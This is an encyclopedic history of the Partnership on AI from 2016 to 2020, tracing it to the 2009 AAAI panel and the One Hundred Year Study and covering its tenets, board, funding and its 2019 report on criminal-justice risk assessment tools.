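# The Founding and Early Years of the Partnership on AI, 2016–2020

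## Earlier efforts: the 2009 AAAI panel and the One Hundred Year Study

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit in which technology companies, academics and civil society groups try to work out good practice for artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. DeepMind (2016) described the partnership's aims as advancing public understanding of AI and formulating best practices on the field's ethical questions.

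PAI's founding chair was Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond. By 2016 he had started two other efforts to study how AI might affect society: a panel of researchers that met in 2009, and a programme at Stanford University planned to last at least a hundred years.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's oldest scientific society. Horvitz chose "AI in the Open World" as the theme of his AAAI presidency. AI was beginning to be used outside the laboratory, and Horvitz (2024) recalls in *A Moment in Time for AI* that he wanted researchers to build systems that worked reliably there and to take some responsibility for the effects. In 2008 he commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel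 members, including the two chairs.

The panel's terms of reference covered jobs, law and ethics, but they also gave considerable space to the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. They mentioned in particular the "intelligence explosion", an idea the statistician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. In this scenario, an AI system could design a better one, which could then design a still better one faster, so that capability would climb steeply and the process would at some point no longer need people. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had described a similar prospect as a coming "singularity".

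Members worked in three subgroups by email and phone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the findings that August in a short interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

The subgroup on shorter-term challenges, led by Milind Tambe, looked for what the chairs called "rough edges", places where AI research affects society and might do harm without extra care. It wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, and on how people and machines could solve problems together, passing control smoothly between them. This collaboration would require machines to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. The members also worried that criminals could use malware that studies a person or an organisation over a long period and then acts in secret, doing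 the victim great harm. The chairs knew of no real case, but the panel thought defensive work should start before one appeared.

David Waltz's subgroup covered ethics and law. It considered who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw, and whether existing law would be adequate once such systems made or advised on decisions about medical treatment or weapons targeting. It also discussed machines that simulate emotions, and how people might respond to a robot that appears to care for them. The subgroup did not settle these questions, but recommended more research involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

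The remaining subgroup, under David McAllester, dealt with the pace of progress and with control. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a singularity, and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup thought that the public, novelists and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems of using AI. It therefore suggested outreach to tell people that the radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report does not give that explanation. The closest it comes is a remark, in another context, that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

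The same subgroup asked for research that fits a little awkwardly with the panel's advice that scientists communicate a low probability of an intelligence explosion. Its members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of a complex system would be valuable, to minimise surprises. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its variants, because only then could anyone say much about how likely each one was.

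Not everyone shared the scepticism. That summer McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that he expected an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself over and over. According to Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009), McAllester would not commit to a date, but said it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. Horvitz's summary later changed. The interim report describes overall scepticism, but his slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), list "differences" over the rise of superintelligence. McAllester's remarks suggest that those differences already existed in 2009.

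The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, chose Asilomar partly for its history and partly because they thought it an excellent place for a meeting. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new way of modifying genetic material. Horvitz and Selman wanted to borrow the idea that scientists have a social responsibility for their work, and they hoped for a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been. They said the comparison went no further. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and had just been through a moratorium on their research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Some panellists thought the sense of urgency about AI came from non-experts and had been stirred up by a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity.

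The effort to calm people started badly. Six panellists presented highlights at a large AI conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to the programme of IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). Ten days later, The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) on its front page, and the headline gave more or less the impression the panel wanted to dispel. The interim report appeared only after that.

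In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the meeting, Selman recalls a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were alarmist. He says a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work after fifty years of trying. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that some other system would supply sight and hearing, and such systems now existed. Much of this progress came from neural networks, after computing power and data had grown by several orders of magnitude. Selman notes that AI researchers had not predicted the networks' success and that many had given up on them.

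He also returned to the comparison with 1975 and added a difference besides urgency. The biologists could physically contain their experiments and ban some of them, whereas AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would struggle to restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, which have many ordinary uses. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems, including provable limits on their behaviour, an approach close to the verification research that the panel had requested in 2009.

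The scepticism about an intelligence explosion has held up poorly. Horvitz and the 2009 panellist Sheila McIlraith co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which judges that one is possible. According to figures it cites from the AI company Anthropic, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, though the academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies.

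### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz came away from the panel thinking that a single study could not deal with most of the issues it had raised. His answer was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a programme of repeated studies that would build on one another and keep an archive. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the memo that frames the project, traces it directly to the panel.

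According to the memo, a university would be the most stable and nurturing home for so long a study. Horvitz proposed the study to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted the proposal that June. Stanford had a leading centre of AI research and was also strong in ethics, law, medicine, psychology and other subjects the study would need. Horvitz provided funding himself, and the endowment is meant to keep the study going for as long as Stanford exists.

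A standing committee with rotating membership oversees the AI100 programme. Every five years it recruits a study panel, which spends about a year assessing how AI has advanced and how it has affected people and society, and then publishes a report with recommendations. The committee can set the panel's terms of reference and commission special studies between panels.

Horvitz's memo suggests eighteen topics, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. One of them is "loss of control of AI systems," which he treats a little differently than the 2009 panel did. He asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely. A study might show that the feared outcome is infeasible, or it might produce guidance for preventing it. He still says that anxieties need attention even when they are unwarranted, and he expects the harm from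 delays in deploying useful AI, in medicine for instance, to continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced.

The first report came sooner than planned. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who chaired the standing committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who chaired the study panel, describe the process in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). The committee had expected to have several years to shape the project, but within months of the launch in late 2014, rapidly growing public interest in AI had shortened the schedule. The seventeen panellists refined their topics in online sessions, drafted the text in one day at an AAAI conference in February 2016, and published it on 1 September. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush left the panel less varied in geography and discipline than they would have liked.

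Four of the seven members of the standing committee (Grosz, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell) had been on the AAAI panel, as had five of the seventeen authors, including Stone.

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) examines eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, healthcare, policing and work, but leaves out military uses. It is firmer on long-term fears than the 2009 panel was. It finds "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and considers machines with lasting goals of their own unlikely in the near future. A summary beside Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes the third AI100 report as finding that the technology has advanced faster than both expectations and governance.

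The 2016 report's policy advice bears more closely on PAI. The report recommends that governments acquire technical expertise in AI, and calls for more public and private money for research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. It warns that poorly informed regulation could stifle innovation. According to Grosz and Stone, it also argues that industry needs to formulate and deploy best practices, and that AI systems should be open enough for disinterested academics, government experts and journalists to examine them. Four weeks after the report came out, five companies announced PAI as a body to formulate and deploy best practices.

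### What passed to the Partnership on AI

Horvitz's memo, the preface to the 2016 report, and Grosz and Stone all explicitly link the AAAI panel to AI100. The link from AI100 to PAI is weaker and consists mostly of Horvitz's involvement in both. On the day the Stanford report appeared, the New York Times article *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* described the companies' still unnamed project and identified Horvitz as both the funder of the Stanford group and one of the executives in the industry talks. Fortune (2016) reported that PAI itself was already in discussions with AAAI when it launched.

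This history does not show that AI100 led to PAI, and the founders' accounts do not say that it did. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* traces PAI to conversations among research scientists at the five companies over the previous year or so, and dates the first informal talk of a nonprofit to 2016, before the launch. Horvitz also mentions early discussions among colleagues in a statement for the Partnership on AI. In his 2024 essay, he writes that the Asilomar retreat "sparked" AI100, but he explains PAI separately, writing that AI now affected so many people that expert studies were not enough and other voices had to be included.

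Any other influence on PAI is inferred from resemblance, though the resemblance is fairly strong. Horvitz's list of subjects for PAI (ethics, privacy, transparency, bias, inclusiveness and safety) is much like the "rough edges" of 2009, except that bias and inclusiveness have no counterpart in the interim report. The methods are similar too. The AAAI panel recommended research and outreach, the AI100 memo called for study and dialogue, and PAI began as a forum for discussion, with no intention of lobbying governments.

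The companies' role in PAI was new. A scientific society had convened the 2009 panel, and a university hosted AI100, which had an endowment. PAI's founders were competitors in the business it would examine, and they had pledged an undisclosed sum to fund it for several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Horvitz told Xconomy that PAI would be "fiercely independent", with people from outside the companies balancing its board. According to the New York Times article, one of the industry's main concerns was that regulators would step in, a worry the researchers at Asilomar had not raised in their report.

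## The founding in 2016: Tenets, board, members and money

### From private talks to a public launch

IBM vice president Guruduth Banavar said the launch followed many years of informal talks, according to WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an NPR report from launch day. The New York Times article *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* first made the plan public on 1 September 2016, relying on four people involved in the project who were not authorized to speak publicly. The companies had not yet settled what the group would do. A memorandum in circulation included a tentative plan to announce the group in mid-September, and DeepMind had asked to take part separately from Google.

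According to someone they had briefed, the organisers modelled their plan on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work together on free expression and privacy. They wanted a "self-policing organization" but did not yet know how it would work. The article described this plan alongside the industry's worry about regulators. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* took the article to imply that the companies cared as much about heading off government regulation as about preventing harm.

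Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose book on harmful algorithms, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, came out that same month, responded furiously on her blog, mathbabe, in *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*. She objected that unnamed insiders at five very powerful companies were promising that AI research would benefit people and not hurt them, but nobody outside could see what they meant by benefit and harm, whom they expected to be harmed, or how they would measure it. "This should be an open, public discussion," she wrote.

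The companies announced PAI four weeks later, on 28 September, at the headquarters of IBM's Watson division in New York. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became interim co-chairs. The other founding representatives were Francesca Rossi of IBM, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Ralf Herbrich of Amazon. DeepMind's request ended in a compromise. According to PAI's governance page, Google and DeepMind share a board seat that rotates between them each year.

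The founders gave several reasons for acting together. Suleyman (2016) wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* that AI's potential to do good made it critical to build "new models of open collaboration and accountability". Herbrich hoped PAI would improve customers' trust, and LeCun said that researchers in industry took the public's trust very seriously. Banavar wanted, among other things, to calm fears and correct misperceptions.

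Journalists noticed that this would also be good for business. Parloff (2016) wrote in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that PAI seemed intended at least partly to defuse public concern. He thought some of the concern was rational, such as the fear of job losses, and some irrational or at least premature, such as the fear of robots ruling the earth. The NPR report gave more immediate grounds for worry. A Microsoft chatbot had learned from Twitter users to post offensive messages, and a Tesla on autopilot had failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, killing the driver.

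Wanting trust is a legitimate motive, since a company can earn it by behaving better. But a company can also gain trust by joining a respectable body and carrying on as before, so it matters a good deal what the founders committed to. Banavar was modest about this, calling PAI foremost a platform for open discussion across the industry and acknowledging that it would not stop rogue uses of AI.

PAI had also promised not to lobby governments, and its tax return for 2020, the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), lists no lobbying expenditure. The promise still left the companies free to lobby on their own account. It also allowed PAI to advise governments, as it did in 2019 with recommendations on visas for AI researchers, which the Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) describes. If the aim was to keep regulators away, a credible self-policing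 body might have achieved that without any lobbying.

### The eight Tenets

The companies set out PAI's principles in eight Tenets, which members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". The table summarises the Tenets' text and sorts it by how much it requires of members.

| Tenet | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible | Aim |
| 2 | Educate and listen to the public, seek feedback from stakeholders and address their questions | Talking and listening |
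| 3 | Study and discuss openly how AI affects ethics, law, society and the economy | Talking and listening |
| 4 | Believe that AI research and development should engage with, and be accountable to, a broad range of stakeholders | Talking and listening |
| 5 | Engage with the business community and have representatives from it, so that its concerns receive attention | Talking and listening |
| 6(a) | Work to protect people's privacy and security | Could be breached |
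| 6(b) | Strive to understand and respect the interests of everyone AI may affect | Aim |
| 6(c) | Work to keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible | Aim |
| 6(d) | Ensure that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints | Could be breached |
| 6(e) | Oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, and promote safeguards and technologies that do no harm | Could be breached |
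| 7 | Believe that people should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate | Aim |
| 8 | Strive for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | Aim |

It would be hard to show that a company had failed in one of the aims, because almost any firm selling an AI product can claim to be trying to benefit as many people as possible. The commitments to talk and listen are a little firmer, because outsiders can see whether a company consults anyone, but a company can meet them by holding a consultation and then ignoring it. Tenet 4 mentions accountability, but as a belief about what AI research needs, without naming anyone to whom members must answer. Business is the only group with its own Tenet, while civil society, which had no seats when the companies launched PAI, is included under the general word "stakeholders".

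Tenet 6(e) is the strongest of the eight. It covers both the development and the use of AI, and it refers to international conventions and human rights law, which exist independently of PAI and the companies. Most people would call it a breach if a member knowingly built a system for a government to track and detain peaceful dissidents.

Ordinary cases would be much harder to judge. Conventions mainly bind states, so a supplier can argue that any violation comes from how its customer uses a lawful product. The Tenet does not list prohibited technologies or specify how likely a violation must be before a member has to object. "Opposing" might mean refusing a contract, criticising another company in public, or raising a concern in private. The second half of 6(e) is too broad to settle any of this, because almost every useful technology does harm in someone's hands.

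In Tenet 7, members state only that they "believe that it is important" for AI systems to be understandable and interpretable, for the purpose of "explaining the technology". They do not promise to explain individual decisions, so someone whom an algorithm has refused a loan gains no right to a reason or an appeal. A firmer Tenet would have been awkward for the founders, who were investing heavily in neural networks, whose workings are notoriously hard to interpret. PAI later found, in interviews it conducted in 2019, that most of the tools organisations used to explain their models served engineers who were debugging them and not the people the models affected, according to its 2020 annual report.

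The Tenets contain no test for deciding whether a member has complied, no duty to report and no penalty. The commitment to "endeavor to uphold" them requires effort, not results, and joining PAI on these terms created no legally binding promise to the public or to other members. PAI's governance page explains how the board admits a Partner but gives no procedure for expelling one that disregards the Tenets. The founders reportedly modeled PAI on the Global Network Initiative. They copied its mixture of companies and nonprofits but not its periodic independent assessments of how member companies apply its principles.

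One argument for starting with general principles and no penalties is that competitors can agree on such a text quickly, and companies might have stayed away from a body that could punish them. Detailed standards could come later, once outsiders had joined. On this view, the Tenets were a way to bring members in, and PAI's value would depend on what those members did after joining.

### The board

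Parloff reported at the launch that PAI would have ten directors, five from the founding companies and the rest from academia and the nonprofit world. Apple was already in talks to join in September 2016, and PAI announced its membership on 27 January 2017. Tom Gruber, who worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri, took the sixth corporate seat. *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (Vanian, 2017) includes a statement from Gruber expressing the hope of advancing AI while protecting consumers' privacy and security.

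PAI named six directors from outside the companies on the same day, and Ravipati, in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*, lists their posts:

- Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic
- Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and president of AAAI
- Deirdre Mulligan, who worked on law and technology at the University of California, Berkeley
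- Carol Rose, head of the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears, a programme officer at the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's top economic adviser

The board scheduled its first meeting for 3 February. In 2026, PAI's bylaws still required equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*.

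If the board decides by simple majority, the equal split between six corporate directors and six others means that neither group can pass anything without at least one vote from the other. The companies therefore cannot overrule the nonprofits, but they can block any proposal by voting together. If the nonprofit directors had wanted to make the Tenets enforceable, for example, the corporate directors could have prevented it by all voting against the change.

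The nonprofit seats did not all go to organizations outside the industry, either. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, but it built AI systems, and Ravipati lists Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its supporters. The companies also held most of the offices. Horvitz, of Microsoft, chaired the board from 2017 until at least 2023. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list Frank Torres, also of Microsoft, as secretary and Verity Harding of DeepMind as treasurer in both 2017 and 2018. Sears held the remaining office, vice chair.

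The same filings suggest that PAI may not always have kept to its rule. They list six directors from each side for 2017. For 2018 they list six from the companies but only three others (Furman, Rose and Sears), with Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan gone. They list five company directors and four others for 2019, and six and five for 2020. These lists may be incomplete. Rose is missing for 2019 but appears for 2018 and 2020, and the 2020 list omits Rebecca Finlay, whom PAI called a board member in February 2021. Still, some nonprofit seats appear to have been empty in 2018, which would have left the nonprofit side with fewer votes than the companies.

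PAI classed all of its voting directors as independent in its tax return for 2020. For tax purposes, this mainly means that a director takes no significant pay from PAI and has no business dealings with it, so an executive of a company that funds PAI can count as independent.

PAI has other safeguards against donor influence. Directors approve the overall strategy, but they do not decide the findings or recommendations of individual projects, even when these conflict with the founding companies' commercial interests. PAI also treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that a company cannot pay for a particular programme and then steer it. These rules prevent the most direct forms of influence, but the board still approves the research agenda and every new member, and for-profit Partners contribute year by year. Staff who know that donors fund their salaries might avoid subjects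 those donors dislike, even if nobody tells them to.

### Members and staff

The Partnership on AI (PAI) announced in May 2017 that it had added 22 organisations, eight for-profit and fourteen nonprofit. They included Intel, Salesforce, Sony, Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit. The board had just held a two-day retreat in Chicago, with three outside guests, including the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. At the retreat, it approved plans for working groups and for a fellowship to help people at nonprofits take part.

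This partly answered O'Neil. The founders had put their names to the project within a month of the leak, and within eight months they had brought in organisations that were used to criticising technology companies and had no obvious reason to protect them. It was still not the public discussion O'Neil had asked for, because the board chose both its guests and its Partners. The companies had also published the Tenets four months before any of the nonprofit directors joined the board. Who might be harmed, and how anyone would measure it, remained unsettled, and the word "harm" appears only once in the Tenets, without a definition.

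When PAI was founded in September 2016, its only members were technology companies, although they were already talking to AAAI and other nonprofits. PAI's governance page later attributed the founding to a coalition of technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions, which makes the founding group sound more balanced than it was.

PAI had no executive director for its first year. On 17 October 2017 it appointed Terah Lyons, who had been a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation. PAI says she had previously advised the US chief technology officer at the White House and helped lead the Obama administration's initiative on the future of AI. Another 21 organisations, including Amnesty International and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the 32 existing members at the same time, according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director*. Partners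 met in Berlin that week for their first workshop.

Membership passed 70 in 2018. By the end of 2019 PAI counted over 100 Partners in 13 countries, including 21 that had joined that year. The annual report for 2020 gives a total of 98: 52 nonprofits, 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and 3 media organisations.

Companies therefore made up about a sixth of the membership and were greatly outnumbered by civil society and academics. But their side was entitled to half the seats on the board, which decided strategy and admissions.

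### Money

Every for-profit Partner makes a yearly charitable contribution. PAI's governance page doesn't give amounts for these contributions or for the founding companies' multi-year grants, but the tax filings that ProPublica collects show how much PAI received in total.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.45m | $0.83m | $6.63m |
| 2018 | $10.25m | $2.99m | $13.89m |
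| 2019 | $6.14m | $7.25m | $12.78m |
| 2020 | $7.72m | $8.48m | $12.02m |

Nearly all of PAI's revenue came from contributions. It received almost $18 million in its first two full years and spent less than $4 million, because it had hardly any staff. It then hired quickly, reaching 38 employees in 2020, and covered deficits in 2019 and 2020 from its savings.

The filings do not show what share of the money came from members. The public copy of the 2020 return lists fourteen large donors by amount, without names. Together they gave about $7.05 million, or 97% of that year's contributions, so PAI depended on a small group of donors even though it had nearly a hundred members. Seven of the fourteen gave exactly $400,000 each, which looks like a standard rate for large companies. These may have been the founding companies, which also number seven if one includes Apple and counts DeepMind separately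 from Google. This is only a guess, since foundations give round sums too. If it is right, the founders supplied a little over a third of PAI's revenue in 2020, and other companies may have added to that.

The MacArthur Foundation also funded PAI, awarding it $1 million in 2017 and $800,000 in 2020, both for general operations, according to the foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*. Sears worked at the foundation and sat on PAI's board, so the overlap between donors and directors extended beyond the companies. Even if PAI had booked all of the first grant in 2017, it would have been only about 13% of that year's revenue. A firm breakdown is available for 2025, when companies provided 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The corporate share was probably higher at the start, when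 the founders' grants supported the organisation.

No single donor could have forced PAI to close by leaving. The largest gift in 2020 was $1.1 million, about 14% of revenue, and PAI ended the year with $10.7 million in unrestricted funds, enough for about fifteen months at its rate of spending at the time. If several large companies had left together, PAI would have had about that long to replace them or cut its staff.

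## The working groups and what they produced, 2018–2020

### From pillars to working groups

PAI divided its field into six "thematic pillars", which its *About Us* lists as safety-critical AI; fair, transparent and accountable AI; labour and the economy; collaboration between people and AI systems; AI's influence on society; and AI for social good. After the board approved working groups in May 2017, the members helped decide where to begin. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist who represented the Association for Computing Machinery, writes in *The Partnership on AI* (2018) that partners discussed the pillars in Berlin that October and then answered surveys, and that PAI launched three groups in spring 2018.

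| Working group | Launch announced | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Labor, and the Economy | 25 April 2018, New York | Elonnai Hickok (Centre for Internet and Society), Michael Chui (McKinsey) |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | 10 May 2018, London | Edward Felten (Princeton), Verity Harding (DeepMind) |
| Safety-Critical AI | 24 May 2018, San Francisco | Peter Eckersley (Electronic Frontier Foundation), Ashish Kapoor (Microsoft) |

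Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from outside industry. By 1 August, when PAI published their charters, the three groups had more than 150 members in total, according to PAI's *Working Group Charters*. In November PAI added groups on human–AI collaboration and on AI's influence on society, according to its *Building a Community of Practice* (2018). Social good was then the only pillar without a working group.

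The labour group was to explore how to limit the disruption AI might cause to workers and labour markets, and it produced a collection of case studies. The fairness group was to develop standards and best practices that would keep AI from undermining equality, due process and civil liberties. Heer, a member of the fairness group, lists four early projects: introductory papers, case studies, contests, and guidance on consulting communities that technology policy tends to overlook.

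The safety group's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, covers present and future systems. The near-term problem was to make AI behave safely in medicine, transport and computer security, where conditions are uncertain and someone may be trying to attack the system. Over the longer term, as AI became more capable, the members wanted "social and technical foundations" for systems that would be predictable and fit the ethics and needs of the people they affect. The charter raises questions about who should define safety, how developers choose a system's constraints and values, how much say users and regulators should have, and how to measure success. Unlike Horvitz's 2014 memo for AI100, it does not mention loss of control. It lists best practices, datasets, test environments and contests as possible products but does not commit the group to any of them.

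### California's Senate Bill 10

PAI's first research report, produced outside the fairness group's four projects, grew out of Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), a 2018 California law that was to abolish cash bail, the money defendants put up to stay out of jail before trial. Every county would instead use a risk assessment tool, a statistical model that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The tool would rate everyone arrested as low, medium or high risk. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), people rated high risk would stay in jail until arraignment, an early court hearing, while court officers could decide whether to hold those rated medium.

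The law left much of the detail to the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts. In November 2018, PAI staff wrote to academic members that there was "room to impact this legislation" and asked them to contribute to a joint statement to the council. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a PAI member, describes what happened next in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019).

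In December, Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose the tools outright, and they rejected technical adjustments meant to make the tools fair. One colleague wrote that the draft treated risk assessment as a technical problem that better data could solve, and so validated the tools' use. Another said that PAI's association with the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofits served "a legitimating function", although none of these organizations had any power in PAI. The four urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to withdraw the lab from PAI. Ito agreed with at least part of the criticism. He told a hedge fund executive that PAI would "water down" what the lab tried to say about bail algorithms, but the lab stayed.

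PAI amended the statement to note that many experts thought a risk score alone could never justify detaining someone without a hearing on their individual case. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession".

Other PAI members meanwhile wrote to the council in their own names. Human Rights Watch (2018) opposed S.B. 10's reliance on profile-based tools and the discretion it gave judges. In *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), Upturn, the AI Now Institute and five other groups called for substantial changes to the draft rules. PAI membership did not silence these organizations, although the joint statement was milder than some of their own submissions.

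EFF also sent comments calling for much of what PAI later recommended: separate scores for separate risks, estimates of confidence, open data, and records that let a defendant challenge a score. Eckersley may be part of the reason for the overlap, since PAI had announced in September 2018 that he was moving from EFF to become its director of research.

### The report of April 2019

By then the project had expanded from California to the whole country. PAI's staff wrote the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* with suggestions or text from about 30 to 40 Partners. The report is an attempt to set out views widely held among AI researchers, and it carries a disclaimer against reading it as the view of any specific member. This allowed PAI to publish without every company and nonprofit agreeing to each line, but it also meant that no member had to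 stand behind the result.

The report distinguishes four baselines for judging a tool:

- whether it is absolutely fair, which no institution is likely to achieve
- whether it is as fair as the available data allow
- whether it improves on current procedures and human judges
- whether it improves on other possible reforms

The choice of comparison matters because a risk assessment tool might improve on cash bail and still be worse than another reform, such as reminding defendants of their court dates, which raises attendance without predicting who will miss court. Participants in PAI's discussions widely preferred comparing tools with other reforms, and the report urges legislatures to do so wherever they can.

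It then sets ten minimum requirements.

| | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data measure what the tool is meant to predict | Arrests are a poor substitute for crimes |
| 2 | Developers measure and reduce bias in the model | Other variables can stand in for race |
| 3 | Different risks get different scores | Missing court and committing a crime have different causes and remedies |
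| 4 | Users can easily interpret predictions | Judges may misread risk categories |
| 5 | Tools give confidence estimates | A 60% risk could mean 55–65% or 30–90% |
| 6 | Users attend training | People tend to trust a machine's output too readily |
| 7 | Policymakers make the policy choices | The cut-off for "high risk" affects how many people go to jail |
| 8 | Designs and data are open to outside review | Trade secrecy prevents scrutiny |
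| 9 | Tools keep records that allow a challenge | Defendants cannot contest a score they cannot reconstruct |
| 10 | Jurisdictions audit tools after deployment | Crime, policing and court practice vary by place |

The first requirement is probably the hardest to meet. A tool for predicting danger to the public needs data on who commits crimes, but courts and police mostly have records of who was arrested. Police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than they arrest white Americans, although the two groups use it at similar rates, so the predictions of a model trained on arrests partly reflect how the police behave. Developers could try to correct the data using surveys of crime victims, but PAI knew of no tool that did this.

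The second requirement involves a conflict between two ideas of fairness that better data would not necessarily remove. One is calibration within groups, which requires that a score of 60% mean a 60% chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. The other is that people who will not be rearrested should have the same chance of being wrongly labeled "high risk" in every group.

Suppose a tool labels people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk, and in each group 60% of those labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk are later rearrested. The tool labels 50 people high risk in the first group and 20 in the second. In the first group, 60 people are never rearrested, and the tool wrongly labels 20 of them, or 33%, as high risk. In the second, 72 are never rearrested, and it wrongly labels 8 of them, or 11%. The labels mean the same thing in both groups, but people who are never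 rearrested are three times as likely to be labeled high risk in the first. When groups differ in their recorded rates of rearrest, a tool generally cannot give its labels the same meaning in each group and also wrongly label people at the same rate, so someone has to choose between these two ideas of fairness. PAI treats that choice as a question of law and ethics as well as statistics.

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead a judge. The report cites a study of one pretrial tool in which only 35% of defendants in the highest category missed court or were rearrested before trial. A judge could naturally guess that the top category on a five-point scale means a risk of 80 to 100%.

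An "overwhelming majority" of the experts PAI consulted agreed that current tools were not ready to help decide whether to detain someone without an individualised hearing. They disagreed on whether better tools could ever justify such detention, and some members had structural and procedural objections that no technical improvement would resolve. PAI itself believed that no existing tool would satisfy properly set standards on all ten points. It said jurisdictions could either stop using the tools in detention decisions until someone had shown that the problems were solved, or try to improve them, which would require major new data collection. It was less concerned about using a tool to release people automatically, because the United States jails so many people.

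### Weighing the charge of whitewashing

Ochigame took a side in the dispute, urging Ito to leave PAI, and had volunteered with Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist group in the coalition that opposed the tools. This does not make the account unreliable, and the emails it quotes are good evidence of what the Media Lab researchers thought at the time, but they contain little of PAI's side. "Whitewashing" was originally Ito's word. According to The Intercept, Ito and Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, discussed in January 2019 how promoting AI ethics had become a whitewashing effort, though they said their first intentions had been nobler. Neither responded to requests for comment.

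The April report is hard to dismiss as whitewash. It says legislatures could stop using the tools to detain people, argues for a comparison that might favour reforms without an algorithm, and warns that officials might set standards "with the aim of being easy to meet". The claim that nonprofits had no power in PAI also seems too strong, since they were entitled to half the board and criticism of the draft changed the statement.

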